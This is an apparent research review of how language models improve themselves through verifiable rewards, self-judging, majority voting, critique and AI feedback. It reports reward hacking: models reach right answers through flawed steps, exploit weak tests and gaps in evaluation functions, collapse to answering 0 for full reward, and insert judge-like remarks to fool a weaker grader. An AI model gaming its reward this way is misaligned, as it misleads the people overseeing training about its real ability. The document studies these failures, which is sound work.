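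Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning into six kinds. The solutions came from a four-billion-parameter model that they had trained with a final-answer reward. One kind is numerical coincidence, as when the model cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4. In another, the error doesn't affect the final answer, as when the model finds x = −5 instead of 5 but the problem asks for |x|. The most frequent kind was a step that needs a condition the model never checked, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. A "miracle step" is a jump to the right result after working that does not lead there.

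Miracle steps probably come partly from memorisation. Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working and looked at its 64 most probable answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other faults. Guessing can't explain these figures, because many of the problems have hundreds of possible answers or more, but the team notes that the link to memorisation is only a correlation. They also tested stronger models on 32 questions that their own model had answered correctly only through faulty working. The share of right answers that rested on unsound reasoning ranged from 4 of 29 for GPT-5 to 12 of 25 for o4-mini. These proportions don't apply to mathematics in general, because the team chose the questions for this fault.

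Yeadon and colleagues gave eight language models the reference answer and asked them to inspect the steps in solutions. With the reference answer, the models flagged 30 percentage points more of the solutions with wrong final answers than without it. They did no better on the 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step (the estimate was 8 points worse, within the margin of error). The researchers also gave seven of the models a solution's own wrong answer and told them it was correct. These models flagged 66 points fewer of the flawed solutions than when they had the true answer. The models were largely comparing final answers, so a reference answer that helps such a grader overall may not help it find false steps behind a right answer.

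### How training passes the fault on

Suppose 40% of a model's solutions reach the right answer through sound reasoning, 20% reach it through flawed reasoning, and 40% reach a wrong answer. A filter on final answers keeps the first two groups. If the next model reproduces its training data exactly, 67% of its solutions are sound and 33% are flawed, so both shares have grown by two thirds. In the next round every answer is right, so the filter removes nothing and the flawed third remains.

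The example gives some support to both sides of a dispute. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that rewarding right answers promotes correct reasoning even when nobody checks the reasoning, and proposes a measure of success that takes the reasoning into account. In the example, the share of sound solutions rose from 40% to 67%. That share will rise whenever sound reasoning produces right answers more often than flawed reasoning does. A method that succeeds on one problem by coincidence should also fail on the next, so a varied set of problems should remove many of these errors.

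Shortcuts that keep working are harder to remove, and reusing the same problems every round favours them. A model that remembers an answer can earn the reward each time, whatever working it shows. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) warns that a self-improving model may appear to be learning to reason when it is only reaching right answers through flawed deductions. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) examines problems that a model fails to learn even though it sometimes gets them right. A language model graded the reasoning behind those right answers, and the grades stayed low throughout training.

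Mang and colleagues tested the reward's effect by training the same base model twice, once on final answers and once on scores from a grader with a checklist for each problem. The checklist run produced 71% fewer miracle steps (50 against 175), although harmless errors rose from 67 to 118 as the solutions became more detailed. With 1,024 attempts at each 2024 AIME problem, the answer-trained model found at least one sound solution to 26.7% of the problems, and the checklist-trained model to 62.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the checklists and judged the results, which could have favoured the checklist run, but a comparison with human verdicts found no such preference.

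A model's reasoning can also stop affecting its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut off a model's reasoning after each piece of text and recorded how probable its final answer already was. They compared each of these probabilities with the probability after the full reasoning and averaged the differences. A score of zero means that the answer was fixed before the model wrote any reasoning, so the reasoning had no influence on it.

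Yu and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model with a final-answer reward on 40 puzzle-like tasks. Accuracy improved, but the working's influence on the answer fell on 19 tasks. On 17, it became harder for a second model to recover the answer from the working alone. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy had gained more than 50 points, presumably because the model couldn't do those without reasoning. Where both were low, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. For these tasks, the outcome check measured skill fairly but gave the designers almost no information about the working.

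### Faulty keys and faulty tests

People write the answer keys and tests, and recent audits found many of them wrong. The audits covered benchmarks, which developers use to compare models, but training rewards come from the same kinds of keys and tests.

| Collection | What the auditors examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 138 of 500 tasks, chosen because a model often failed them | 59.4% faulty |
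| SWE-bench Pro (longer software tasks) | All 731 public tasks, with close review of 286 | 27.4% or 34.1% broken, depending on the reviewers |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | The full set of 350 problems | Errors in 42% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 99 questions that need several steps of reasoning | 16 reference answers wrong or unphysical |

SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from real repairs to open-source software. A model receives a description of the problem and the code, and hidden tests check its repair. Three engineers vetted each task in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least 59.4% had serious faults in the tests or the description. Because the audit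 selected tasks that o3 had failed, the rate for the whole set is probably lower, and would be 16% if the other 362 tasks were all sound.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required details the description never mentioned. One test imports a function called get_annotation, so a working repair that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One description asks for a single missing root in an equation solver, but the tests also cover two other faults that the original programmer fixed at the same time.

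Models can pass tests like these by relying on memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. Its written reasoning for one of them mentioned that a later release of the software had introduced the parameter the tests required. All the frontier models that OpenAI examined could reproduce either the original fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks.

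OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents working with a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, and software engineers counted 249. An independent audit in a LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. OpenAI's definition of a broken task is broader and includes tasks whose tests let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. The best models had by then reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, the models must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the whole set.

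In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, even though expert mathematicians had written and vetted all of them. The final share was higher. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a revision in June that corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

The program that compares an answer with the key can also be wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that gave a rope's tension as P/(3√6) and received no credit, although this equals the key's answer of √6P/18. On three collections drawn from published exercises, physicists examined 152 apparent failures by GPT-5.6 Sol and attributed 148 to the grader, the key or the question. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, corrections raised the model's score from 47.3% to 78.7%.

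That second figure needs care because the number of questions also fell, from 202 to 116. The auditors looked only at questions on which every attempt had apparently failed, so removing the bad ones was almost bound to raise the score. They could not find wrong answers that the grader had accepted. The audit of SWE-bench Verified has the same limitation, which matters for training because models learn from the wrong answers that graders accept.

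### Training against a faulty check

In RLVR, a test that rejects every correct solution does limited damage, because a group of solutions with identical rewards has no effect on the update. A wrong answer key does more damage if the model sometimes matches it. Matching solutions get a larger advantage when fewer in the group match. If one of 16 solutions matches the wrong key, it gets an advantage of +3.87, and each of the others, including any that are correct, gets −0.26.

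A verifier's random errors tend to average out because they fall on different solutions each time. Earlier work that Chuyifei Zhang cites found little loss with up to 15% random errors. But a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, so its errors don't average out. Zhang cites another audit, which found that the tests for 25–28.5% of the tasks examined in two collections for training coding models accept at least one wrong solution.

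To study how weak tests affect training, Chuyifei Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 MBPP exercises under two rewards. One run rewarded programs that passed the original three or so tests per exercise, and the other rewarded those that passed the hundred or so extra tests, with everything else the same. The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points. Of the 2,821 programs that passed the weak tests but failed the larger suite, about half contained real bugs, and most of the rest reflected quirks in the tests. Yet on new exercises the run with the stronger tests finished only 0.2 points ahead. The results ruled out a loss from the weak tests larger than the 1.5-point margin fixed in advance.

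The share of wrongly accepted programs also didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs. So the weak tests seem to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the model to look for more. This result is reassuring only for short exercises, small models and 400 training steps. In another team's arithmetic experiments, which the paper cites, systematic false acceptances held training back or made it collapse, depending on their pattern. The wrongly accepted programs were also real attempts to solve the programming exercises, unlike those of coding agents that learn to exploit their tests.

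A designer can find many of the weak spots in the tests before training. Chuyifei Zhang sampled 16 solutions per exercise from the untrained model and counted those that passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. These counts were a good predictor of where false rewards would later occur (rank correlation 0.80).

### Two loops with a program as judge

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, improves programs without changing the model's parameters. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluation function that runs any candidate program and returns a score. In each round, the system takes some earlier programs from a database, gives them and their scores to Gemini models, and asks for changes. It then runs the changed programs and stores them with their scores.

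Each program that AlphaEvolve stores is an intermediate answer, and one that scores poorly now may still have good descendants. AlphaEvolve keeps a varied population as well as the top scorers, so that promising lines of programs have time to develop. It doesn't try to predict how good a program's descendants will be.

The evaluation function can verify an exact result or measure performance under particular conditions. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for repeated use of Strassen's 1969 method. Anyone can confirm that the new method is exactly correct by expanding the algebra. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, but this figure is a measurement that applies to Google's machines and workload.

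In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues later applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known results on most and improved several. The search also exploited gaps in the evaluation functions, for instance when a function checked only a finite number of points for a condition that had to hold everywhere. For some problems they added AlphaProof, a system that writes formal proofs, to turn a pattern found by search into a theorem. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) added training, so that an eight-billion-parameter model learns from the scores while it searches.

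Absolute Zero, by Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), has the model set its own problems, whereas AlphaEvolve needs a person to set each one. Each task consists of a short program, an input and an output, with one of the three hidden. The model proposes the program and the input, and Python runs the program on that input to get the output. Proposals that crash or give different results on repeated runs don't count. The same model then tries to supply the missing part. If the input is missing, any input that produces the right output passes, since there may be several.

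The proposer's reward is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed, or 0 if no attempt succeeds. A task solved in one of eight attempts earns 0.875, and one solved in all eight earns 0. Starting from a single trivial program and using no human-written tasks, a seven-billion-parameter coding model improved its average score from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics benchmarks and from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding benchmarks.

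Python verifies the outputs here, but it doesn't check whether the tasks are worth learning from. The proposer's reward favors difficult tasks, and a difficult task can be useless for training. *Self-play SWE-RL* (2025), from Meta, applied the idea to more practical work. Its agent plants bugs in real software, each defined by tests, and then repairs them. The agent gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro, the two benchmarks that OpenAI later found faulty.

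### Tasks within reach of these checks

*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes RLVR as limited to verifiable tasks such as mathematics and competitive programming. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* lists creative writing, open-ended questions and complex agent work among the tasks that lack a deterministic check, because several outcomes may be valid and their quality depends on context or later consequences.

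Even in programming and mathematics, these checks cover only part of the work. Tests check what a program does but usually not whether another programmer can maintain it. Much of mathematics consists of proofs in ordinary prose, which neither an answer key nor Lean can check as they stand, so some teams train models to grade them. Problem-setters can often avoid this problem by asking for a number or formula that is hard to find without the proof. FrontierMath does this and requires each answer to be a Python object that a program can compare with the key.

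Changing the question in this way also changes which errors occur in a loop. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) examines models' solutions to olympiad problems. The models argued from examples or by trial and error more often when a problem had a final answer, and invented facts or made unverified claims more often when it had none. A loop restricted to problems with final answers will therefore contain fewer invented facts and unverified claims, and its outcome check won't penalise arguing from examples or by trial and error when the answer is right.

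## Letting the model judge its own answers

When a task has no answer key, tests or proof checker, the easiest verifier to use is the model that wrote the answers. Zhang's majority-vote run finished within a point of the run that used the answer key. The data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, implies that training a model on its own output creates no new information, so the starting model must already have contained something useful that its ordinary answers didn't show.

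### The generation-verification gap

One explanation is that checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so a poor solver can still be a fair judge. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, turn this idea into a quantity that a designer can measure before any training. Let J(f) be the accuracy of model f. A verifier g gives each answer a score u, and a function w turns the score into a weight, such as 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect". Reweighting f's answers in this way produces a new distribution, f[w(u)]. The generation-verification gap is the change in accuracy:

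gap(f, g) = J(f[w(u)]) − J(f).

When f and g are the same model, the gap measures how much accuracy the model gains by filtering its answers with its own judgement. Song and colleagues illustrate this with a question about what a babysitter earns for 50 minutes at $12 an hour. Three of the model's five answers give the correct $10, so J(f) is 60%. The verifier passes two of the right answers and one wrong one, so the accuracy of the answers that pass is 66.7%. The gap is 6.7 percentage points, even though the verifier misjudged two of the five answers.

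More generally, suppose a model is right with probability p, and the verifier passes right answers at rate a and wrong ones at rate b. Accuracy after filtering is pa / (pa + (1 − p)b), which exceeds p whenever a is larger than b. A weak verifier doesn't help much on hard problems, though. In the babysitting example a is 2/3 and b is 1/2, and at those rates filtering would raise accuracy from 5% to only 6.6%.

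Measuring the gap also avoids crediting the verifier with gains that have other causes. When Song and colleagues fine-tuned models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on their own selected answers, accuracy in the first round rose by more than the gap. The extra gain came from the models learning to format their answers as the benchmark required.

### Where models have a gap and where they don't

Song and colleagues measured the gap in models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 128 answers per question and one verdict on each answer. On mathematics problems, medium-sized and large models had a positive gap when they wrote out their reasoning before their verdict. Some medium-sized models had no positive gap when they only labelled the answer "correct" or "incorrect". The smallest models, including Llama-2 with seven billion parameters, had no gap or a negative one under nearly every method.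 With the more reliable methods, the relative gap, which divides the gain by the room left for improvement, grew steadily with the computing power used for pre-training.

The results were different for trivia questions and for small Sudoku puzzles on a 4 × 4 grid:

| Qwen-2 model | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap (points) | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 6.5% | −0.1 | 0.7% | −0.1 |
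| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

It makes sense that there is no gap on trivia, because recognising the right answer takes the same remembered fact as producing it. More surprisingly, only the largest models judged Sudoku better than they solved it. In theory every model should, because checking a completed grid only means looking for repeated numbers, whereas solving one takes a search. Song and colleagues suspect that most models saw many examples of checked mathematics in pre-training but few of checked Sudoku grids. A designer therefore can't infer the gap from the task and has to measure it on some questions with known answers.

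The gap also depends on which model's answers the verifier is judging, because the errors that a strong model still makes are harder to spot. On GSM8K, the 72-billion-parameter model raised accuracy by 24.9 points when it filtered the smallest model's answers, but by only 2.4 points when it filtered its own. When the smallest model filtered the largest model's answers, accuracy fell by 4.1 points.

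This is a problem for a loop, because the model gets stronger each round. Song and colleagues ran several rounds on GSM8K, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three, whatever the model's size. Single answers became more accurate over the rounds, but the chance that at least one of many answers was right went down. This is probably because the verifier failed to recognise some rare correct answers, and training on the answers it accepted made them rarer, until the model stopped writing them and later rounds could no longer select them.

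### Sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory of what happens when a model is repeatedly trained using its own judgments of its answers. The paper uses "self-reward" for any score that a model gives its own answers, and "sharpening" for any process that shifts probability towards the answers with the highest self-reward. In this theory, the training makes the model routinely write answers that it already rated highly but seldom wrote, without adding knowledge.

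The simplest self-reward is the log-probability of the complete answer, log π(y | x), and even this can favour answers that the model seldom writes. Suppose the model starts its answer with word A with probability 0.6 and word B with probability 0.4. After A there are ten equally likely continuations, so each complete answer has probability 0.06. After B, one continuation has probability 0.9, giving a complete answer with probability 0.36. Choosing the most probable word at each stage leads to A and misses this answer, which is six times as probable as any that begins with A. Computing the probability of a given answer is easy, even when finding the most probable answer is intractable.

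A designer can sharpen a model by sampling N answers per question, keeping the most probable one and fine-tuning on it. The alternative is reinforcement learning with the log-probability as the reward and a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model. The best possible result is then

π_new(y | x) ∝ π(y | x)^(1 + 1/β).

Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. A β of 1 squares these probabilities, and after rescaling they become 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%. With a β of 0.25 they become about 92%, 7% and 1%. The order never changes, so as β shrinks, accuracy rises from 50% towards 100% if the top answer is right, but falls from 30% towards zero if the second answer is right.

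The number of samples needed depends on how often the model already writes its top-rated answer. If the probability is 1 in 1,000, it takes about 1,000 samples to see the answer once. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every method that only samples answers and looks up their probabilities has a sampling requirement of this kind. Reinforcement learning that explores unusual answers can sometimes work with fewer samples.

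The claim that the top-rated answer is right rests on experiments, not on the theory. Huang and colleagues found that when Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, answered MATH problems, its correct answers tended to be more probable than its wrong ones. They also tried choosing the most probable of 50 answers with seven models on six tasks, and this often beat picking the most probable word at each step. Fine-tuning on answers chosen this way also improved the models.

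### Majority vote as a reward

For problems with a short final answer, the model can judge its answers without writing a verdict at all. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) use agreement among the model's own solutions as the reward:

1. The model writes n solutions to each problem in a batch.
2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most common one as the pseudo-label.
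3. Each solution earns 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. One reinforcement-learning update follows, and the updated model starts on the next batch.

Suppose the model writes eight solutions to a problem. Four give the answer 12, three give 15 and one gives 9. The most common answer, 12, becomes the pseudo-label. The average reward is 0.5, so the four solutions with the answer 12 get an advantage of +0.5 and the others get −0.5. If the right answer is 15, the update makes all three correct solutions less probable and makes 12 more likely to win the next vote.

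Voting helps if the model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake. On a question with only two possible answers, if each solution is right with probability 0.6, a majority of 15 solutions is right 79% of the time. If the probability is 0.4, the majority is right only 21% of the time, which is worse than using a single solution. Training mixes many such questions, and the updates from wrong votes can partly cancel across a batch.

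Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by treating the most common answer among 32 of its solutions to each problem as correct. They trained on three collections of problems and tested on competition problems from outside them. When trained on MATH or old AIME problems, the model reached about the same peak accuracy with this majority voting as with true answers. Majority voting roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy with each of the three collections.

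The third collection, DAPO, contains about 17,400 competition problems and is harder than MATH. At first, accuracy with majority voting again tracked accuracy with true answers, but it peaked after about 400 to 600 updates and then fell sharply, while training on true answers kept improving accuracy slowly. The peak was about 75% of the accuracy that training on true answers eventually reached. As accuracy fell, the reward from the model's own votes suddenly jumped, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought training was going unusually well. The same collapse occurred on MATH once training went beyond two passes through the problems.

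### One answer to every question

The reward causes this collapse. If N(a) of the n solutions to a problem give the most common answer a, the average reward is N(a)/n, which reaches its maximum of 1 when all n solutions agree. A model that answers 0 to everything therefore earns the same reward as one that solves every problem correctly. Answering 0 is far easier to learn, because the same answer earns full reward on every new problem. Once all the solutions agree, every advantage is zero, so further updates from the votes can't correct the model.

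Shafayat and colleagues found that their collapsed model wrote solutions that were close to random text, followed by nearly the same final answer for every problem.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe a model that still reasoned correctly but gave wrong final answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a majority-vote reward. On a question about preparing a sucrose solution of a given strength, the model correctly calculated that the solution needed 68.4 g of sucrose. On another, about the top speed of a wheel under friction, it derived the right formula. It then gave 0 as its final answer to both questions and earned the full reward. A verifier that checked only the steps would have found little wrong with either solution.

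Shafayat and colleagues also trained their model on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, without using the answers. For nearly every problem, the model settled on a single response, yet its accuracy stayed high. They conjecture that with so few problems, the model reaches agreement on each one separately, and the reward then stops driving further change.

How well majority voting works also depends on the starting model. All the runs by Shafayat and colleagues used a Qwen model that its developers had specialised for mathematics. Rahman and colleagues compared several models on about 1,000 problems, after removing those that a model always or never solved. Only the mathematics-specialised model made lasting gains under majority voting, in both mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-3B improved in science for about 500 updates and then collapsed. A three-billion-parameter Llama model got worse at mathematics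 while its reward increased.

### Rewards for confidence and low entropy

Other self-rewards measure how sure the model is of each word. Rahman and colleagues tested one called self-certainty. At each position in a solution, self-certainty compares the model's probabilities for the next word, p, with the uniform distribution U, which gives every word the same probability. The reward is the average of D(U‖p) over all positions, where D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

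With a vocabulary of only two words, a 50/50 prediction scores 0, a 90/10 prediction scores 0.51 and a 99/1 prediction scores 1.61. The score has no upper limit, so the model can always raise it by becoming more certain. It also depends on every word in the solution, not only the final answer, so more predictable wording raises it too. In the tests by Rahman and colleagues, training on self-certainty collapsed in every setting. On mathematics problems, the mathematics-specialised model, which had done well with majority voting, collapsed after about 200 updates.

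Another option is to reward low entropy. In the two-word example, the entropy is 0.69 for the 50/50 prediction, 0.33 for 90/10 and 0.06 for 99/1. Unlike self-certainty, this reward has a ceiling, because entropy can't fall below zero. Rahman and colleagues mention a 2025 report that minimising entropy can replace a checked reward, but did not test this themselves. As with self-certainty, a model that is certain of a wrong answer gets the same reward as one that is equally certain of the right answer.

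### Close votes that early luck decides

In the ideal case of sharpening, the answer that is most probable at the start always wins. Real training relies on small samples, so a different answer can win by chance. Suppose a model answers B with probability 30% and D with probability 28%. D will often get more votes than B in a group of eight solutions, and the update then makes D more probable, which helps it win the next vote.

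Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, studied such races on questions where two answers start with similar probabilities. They count a question as locked in once one answer reaches a probability of 95%. In part of the study, they continued training after lock-in, and none of the 1,792 locked-in questions switched to another answer.

Their theory starts with a simplified model in which each answer has its own adjustable score, and a higher score means a higher probability. Let ζ be the difference between the scores of the two leading answers at the start, and η the size of each update. When ζ and η are small, the chance that the runner-up wins is approximately

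P(Z > ζ / (σ√η)),

where Z is a standard normal variable and σ is a constant that sums up the noise in the votes. With an exact tie, each leader wins half the time. In one of the paper's illustrations, with eight solutions per vote, the runner-up wins 30% of the time. By the formula, making the updates a quarter as large would cut this to about 15%. Smaller updates protect the early leader, which is useful only when the leader is right.

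In a real network the answers share parameters, so an update that makes a third answer less probable also shifts the two leading answers, often by different amounts. The simple formula ignores this effect and performed badly. To make it fit the observed outcomes, Hwang and colleagues would have had to assume updates 12 to 40 times their actual size.

To predict which answer would win, Hwang and colleagues measured, before training, how an update to each answer's score moves all the other scores. They then simulated the training many times with those measured effects held fixed. They recorded the resulting forecasts before any real run, and these predicted the winner better than a statistical model fitted to the outcomes afterwards. In the main settings, the simulation's Brier score, the average squared error of a probability forecast, was 0.057 to 0.084 lower than the statistical model's.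 The forecasts were better at ranking questions by risk than at giving exact probabilities, and Hwang and colleagues do not claim that they are well calibrated.

The study tested only multiple-choice questions, where every answer was a single token, one of ten letters. The largest model had seven billion parameters, and all the training used LoRA, which adjusts small added matrices and leaves the original parameters alone. The training also omitted GRPO's usual limits on each update and its usual penalty for moving away from a reference model. It is still unknown whether anyone can forecast lock-in for long written solutions.

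Chance can also help when the leading answer is wrong and the runner-up is correct, as was initially the case for 113 of the smaller Qwen model's 500 questions. Joint training makes it more common for the runner-up to overtake the leader, because each question's updates disturb the others. When Hwang and colleagues trained 64 questions together, the early leader won 68% of the time, compared with 83% when they trained the questions separately. They suggest using the forecasts, which need no answer key, to choose which questions to label, because a known answer helps most when the outcome is still uncertain.

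### Repairs for majority voting

The simplest fix is to stop training before the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, or about 170 problems, and used the known answers to track accuracy. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same point on this set as on the other tests, so stopping there preserved almost all of the gain. Such an anchor, a check kept outside the training loop, can't raise the model's accuracy above that peak, which on DAPO was still well below the result of training on true answers.

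Another repair keeps the labels from changing as the model trains. The starting model votes once on every problem, and the winning answers serve as the key for the rest of training. Answering 0 to everything no longer scores well, because it matches only the problems whose stored answer is 0. In experiments by Shafayat and colleagues, this kept training stable and worked about as well as updating the votes. A judge that changes with the model is harder to stabilise.

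If the answer key is fixed, wrong answers chosen by vote are never corrected. Rahman and colleagues replaced a share of the true answers with the model's own most common wrong answer, which is what a failed vote would produce. With up to 30% of the answers wrong, most models learned nearly as well as from a clean key. Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science with 70% wrong, but Llama models did clearly worse from 50% upwards. These results suggest that a designer can tolerate quite a few wrong votes, but how many depends on the model and the subject.

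Shafayat and colleagues also tried training on only the easiest third of DAPO. They selected the problems by how strongly the model's votes agreed, which takes no answer key. The model kept improving over three passes through these problems and reached about the same accuracy as a model trained on true answers for all of DAPO. This is the best result for a repair without labels. However, it comes from a single starting model, and the paper describes the collapse as delayed rather than ruled out. The method also leaves out the hard problems, which are the most likely to lack answer keys.

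Rahman and colleagues changed the model before the loop began. Majority voting had produced no useful gains for a standard three-billion-parameter Llama model. They took the raw version of the same model, trained it further on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, and then fine-tuned it on 43,500 problems with written-out reasoning. Majority voting then improved the model. Fine-tuning on only the final solutions to the same problems did not have this effect. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the model's reasoning supports its answers, because a model that reaches answers some other way can raise its reward without learning to reason. But they had kept only reasoning that ended in the right answer, so their method still depends on an external check, made before the loop begins.

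### Asking the model for a critique

Voting identifies the most common answer, but not what is wrong with the others. A model can also critique its own solution and then revise it. Acting as a verifier, the model reads the solution and accepts or rejects it with comments. After a rejection, the model acts as a solver and uses the comments to write a new version. This loop continues until the verifier accepts a solution or the model reaches a limit on the number of attempts. The process can improve answers without any training.

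Early results were discouraging. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) cite a line of critical work that began with a 2023 paper by Huang and others (not the team behind sharpening). They say that models' critiques are shallow, so further attempts can build on reasoning that looks plausible but is wrong. They found the same failure in a newer model, Qwen3-8B. As it critiqued and revised its solutions to hard mathematics problems, it rated them more favourably while accuracy stalled. On the hardest science questions, untrained self-critique raised accuracy only from 1.5% to 2.1%.

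Their remedy relies on a model finding errors more easily when it has a correct solution to compare against. They use the same model as both teacher and student. Both roles see the problem and an attempt, but only the teacher sees the reference solution. Training moves the student's critiques towards those the teacher would give, and an additional reward encourages correct verdicts. After training, the student critiques attempts without a reference solution.

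Wu and Raghunathan tested the trained verifier on problems that Qwen3-8B solved in fewer than 20% of its attempts, or never in 32 attempts. The solver stayed the same, and each loop ran for up to 20 rounds of critique and revision.

| Problems | No critique | Untrained self-critique | Trained verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, solved occasionally | 11.5% | 11.4% | 42.4% |
| Science, never solved in 32 attempts | 1.5% | 2.1% | 21.0% |

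The gains in mathematics were smaller. On problems the model occasionally solved, accuracy reached 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with the untrained one. When the two verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, the trained verifier's picks were three to five times as likely to be right.

Training on verdicts alone helped only slightly, so much of the gain seems to come from better explanations of what went wrong. Wu and Raghunathan tested this by supplying the true verdict on every attempt and varying only the comments. On the occasionally solved mathematics problems, the untrained model's comments added 5.2 points over just saying that the solution seemed wrong, and the trained verifier's comments added another 3.2.

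Despite its name, self-trained verification requires reference solutions during training. It shows that a model can learn from solved problems to find errors in answers to new problems that have no reference solution. It doesn't show that a model can judge itself without any outside information. Most of the evidence comes from one family of models, and the new problems were similar to the training problems.

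The critiques can also help train the solver. Wu and Raghunathan took a solver that had stopped improving under ordinary training on final answers and continued training it with critiques. The reward still came from the true answer, and the verifier only supplied comments. On the occasionally solved mathematics problems, first-attempt accuracy, before any critique, rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. The same amount of extra ordinary training produced no gain.

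In this experiment, critiques helped even when the verifier was untrained. Across both groups of mathematics problems, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.8% when the solver trained on its own critiques, and to 31.2% when it trained on the trained verifier's. A bad critique could waste an attempt but could not produce a reward by itself, because the answer key still determined what counted as correct. When an answer key is available, the model's judgement is safer as advice to the solver than as the reward.

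## Judging answers that no program can check

Medical advice, legal arguments, research plans and proofs in ordinary prose have no answer key. Instead, a person or an older model that the developers trust can mark each answer right or wrong. But if this grader knows less than the model being trained, the model can raise its score with wrong answers that the grader marks as right.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured how badly training on another model's verdicts can go wrong. This kind of training is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the only judge, and used the known answers only to measure the results. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems, and the model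 in training soon became better at them than the judge.

The reward kept rising, while accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained remarks written as if by the judge or a critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A team without known answers to check against could not have seen the peak, so it would not have known when to stop training.

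### Iterated amplification

One remedy is to give the reader only questions that are easy enough to judge. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a way to build up from such questions to harder ones, called iterated amplification. Let H be a person and X the model. Four processes run side by side:

1. H takes a question Q, puts a series of sub-questions to X, and writes an answer A after seeing the replies.
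2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to imitate H's sub-questions and final answers.
3. H′ takes H's place and works with X on many more questions, which produces a large set of pairs (Q, A).
4. X trains on these pairs until it can answer Q with A directly, without splitting anything.

At first the model, X, replies at random, so the human expert, H, can answer only questions that need no help. X learns those answers, H can then use X to answer slightly harder questions, and the range of questions H can answer keeps growing. There is no reward function. A correct answer is whatever H would conclude with the help of X, which itself learned from H working with an earlier version of X.

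One experimental task shows how this builds up. The task is to find where a given item ends up after a permutation of 64 items is applied k times. H can look up the effect of a single application. For k = 13, H asks X where the item is after 6 applications, asks where an item in that position is after another 6, and looks up the last one. X can answer for 6 because it has already learned from H how to combine two sets of 3 applications, and H can do 3 unaided.

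| Task | How H splits the question | Calls to H during training |
|---|---|---|
| Follow an item through up to 63 rearrangements | Does half of them, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Find the value of a variable defined by other variables | Evaluates the variables in its definition | 6,000 |
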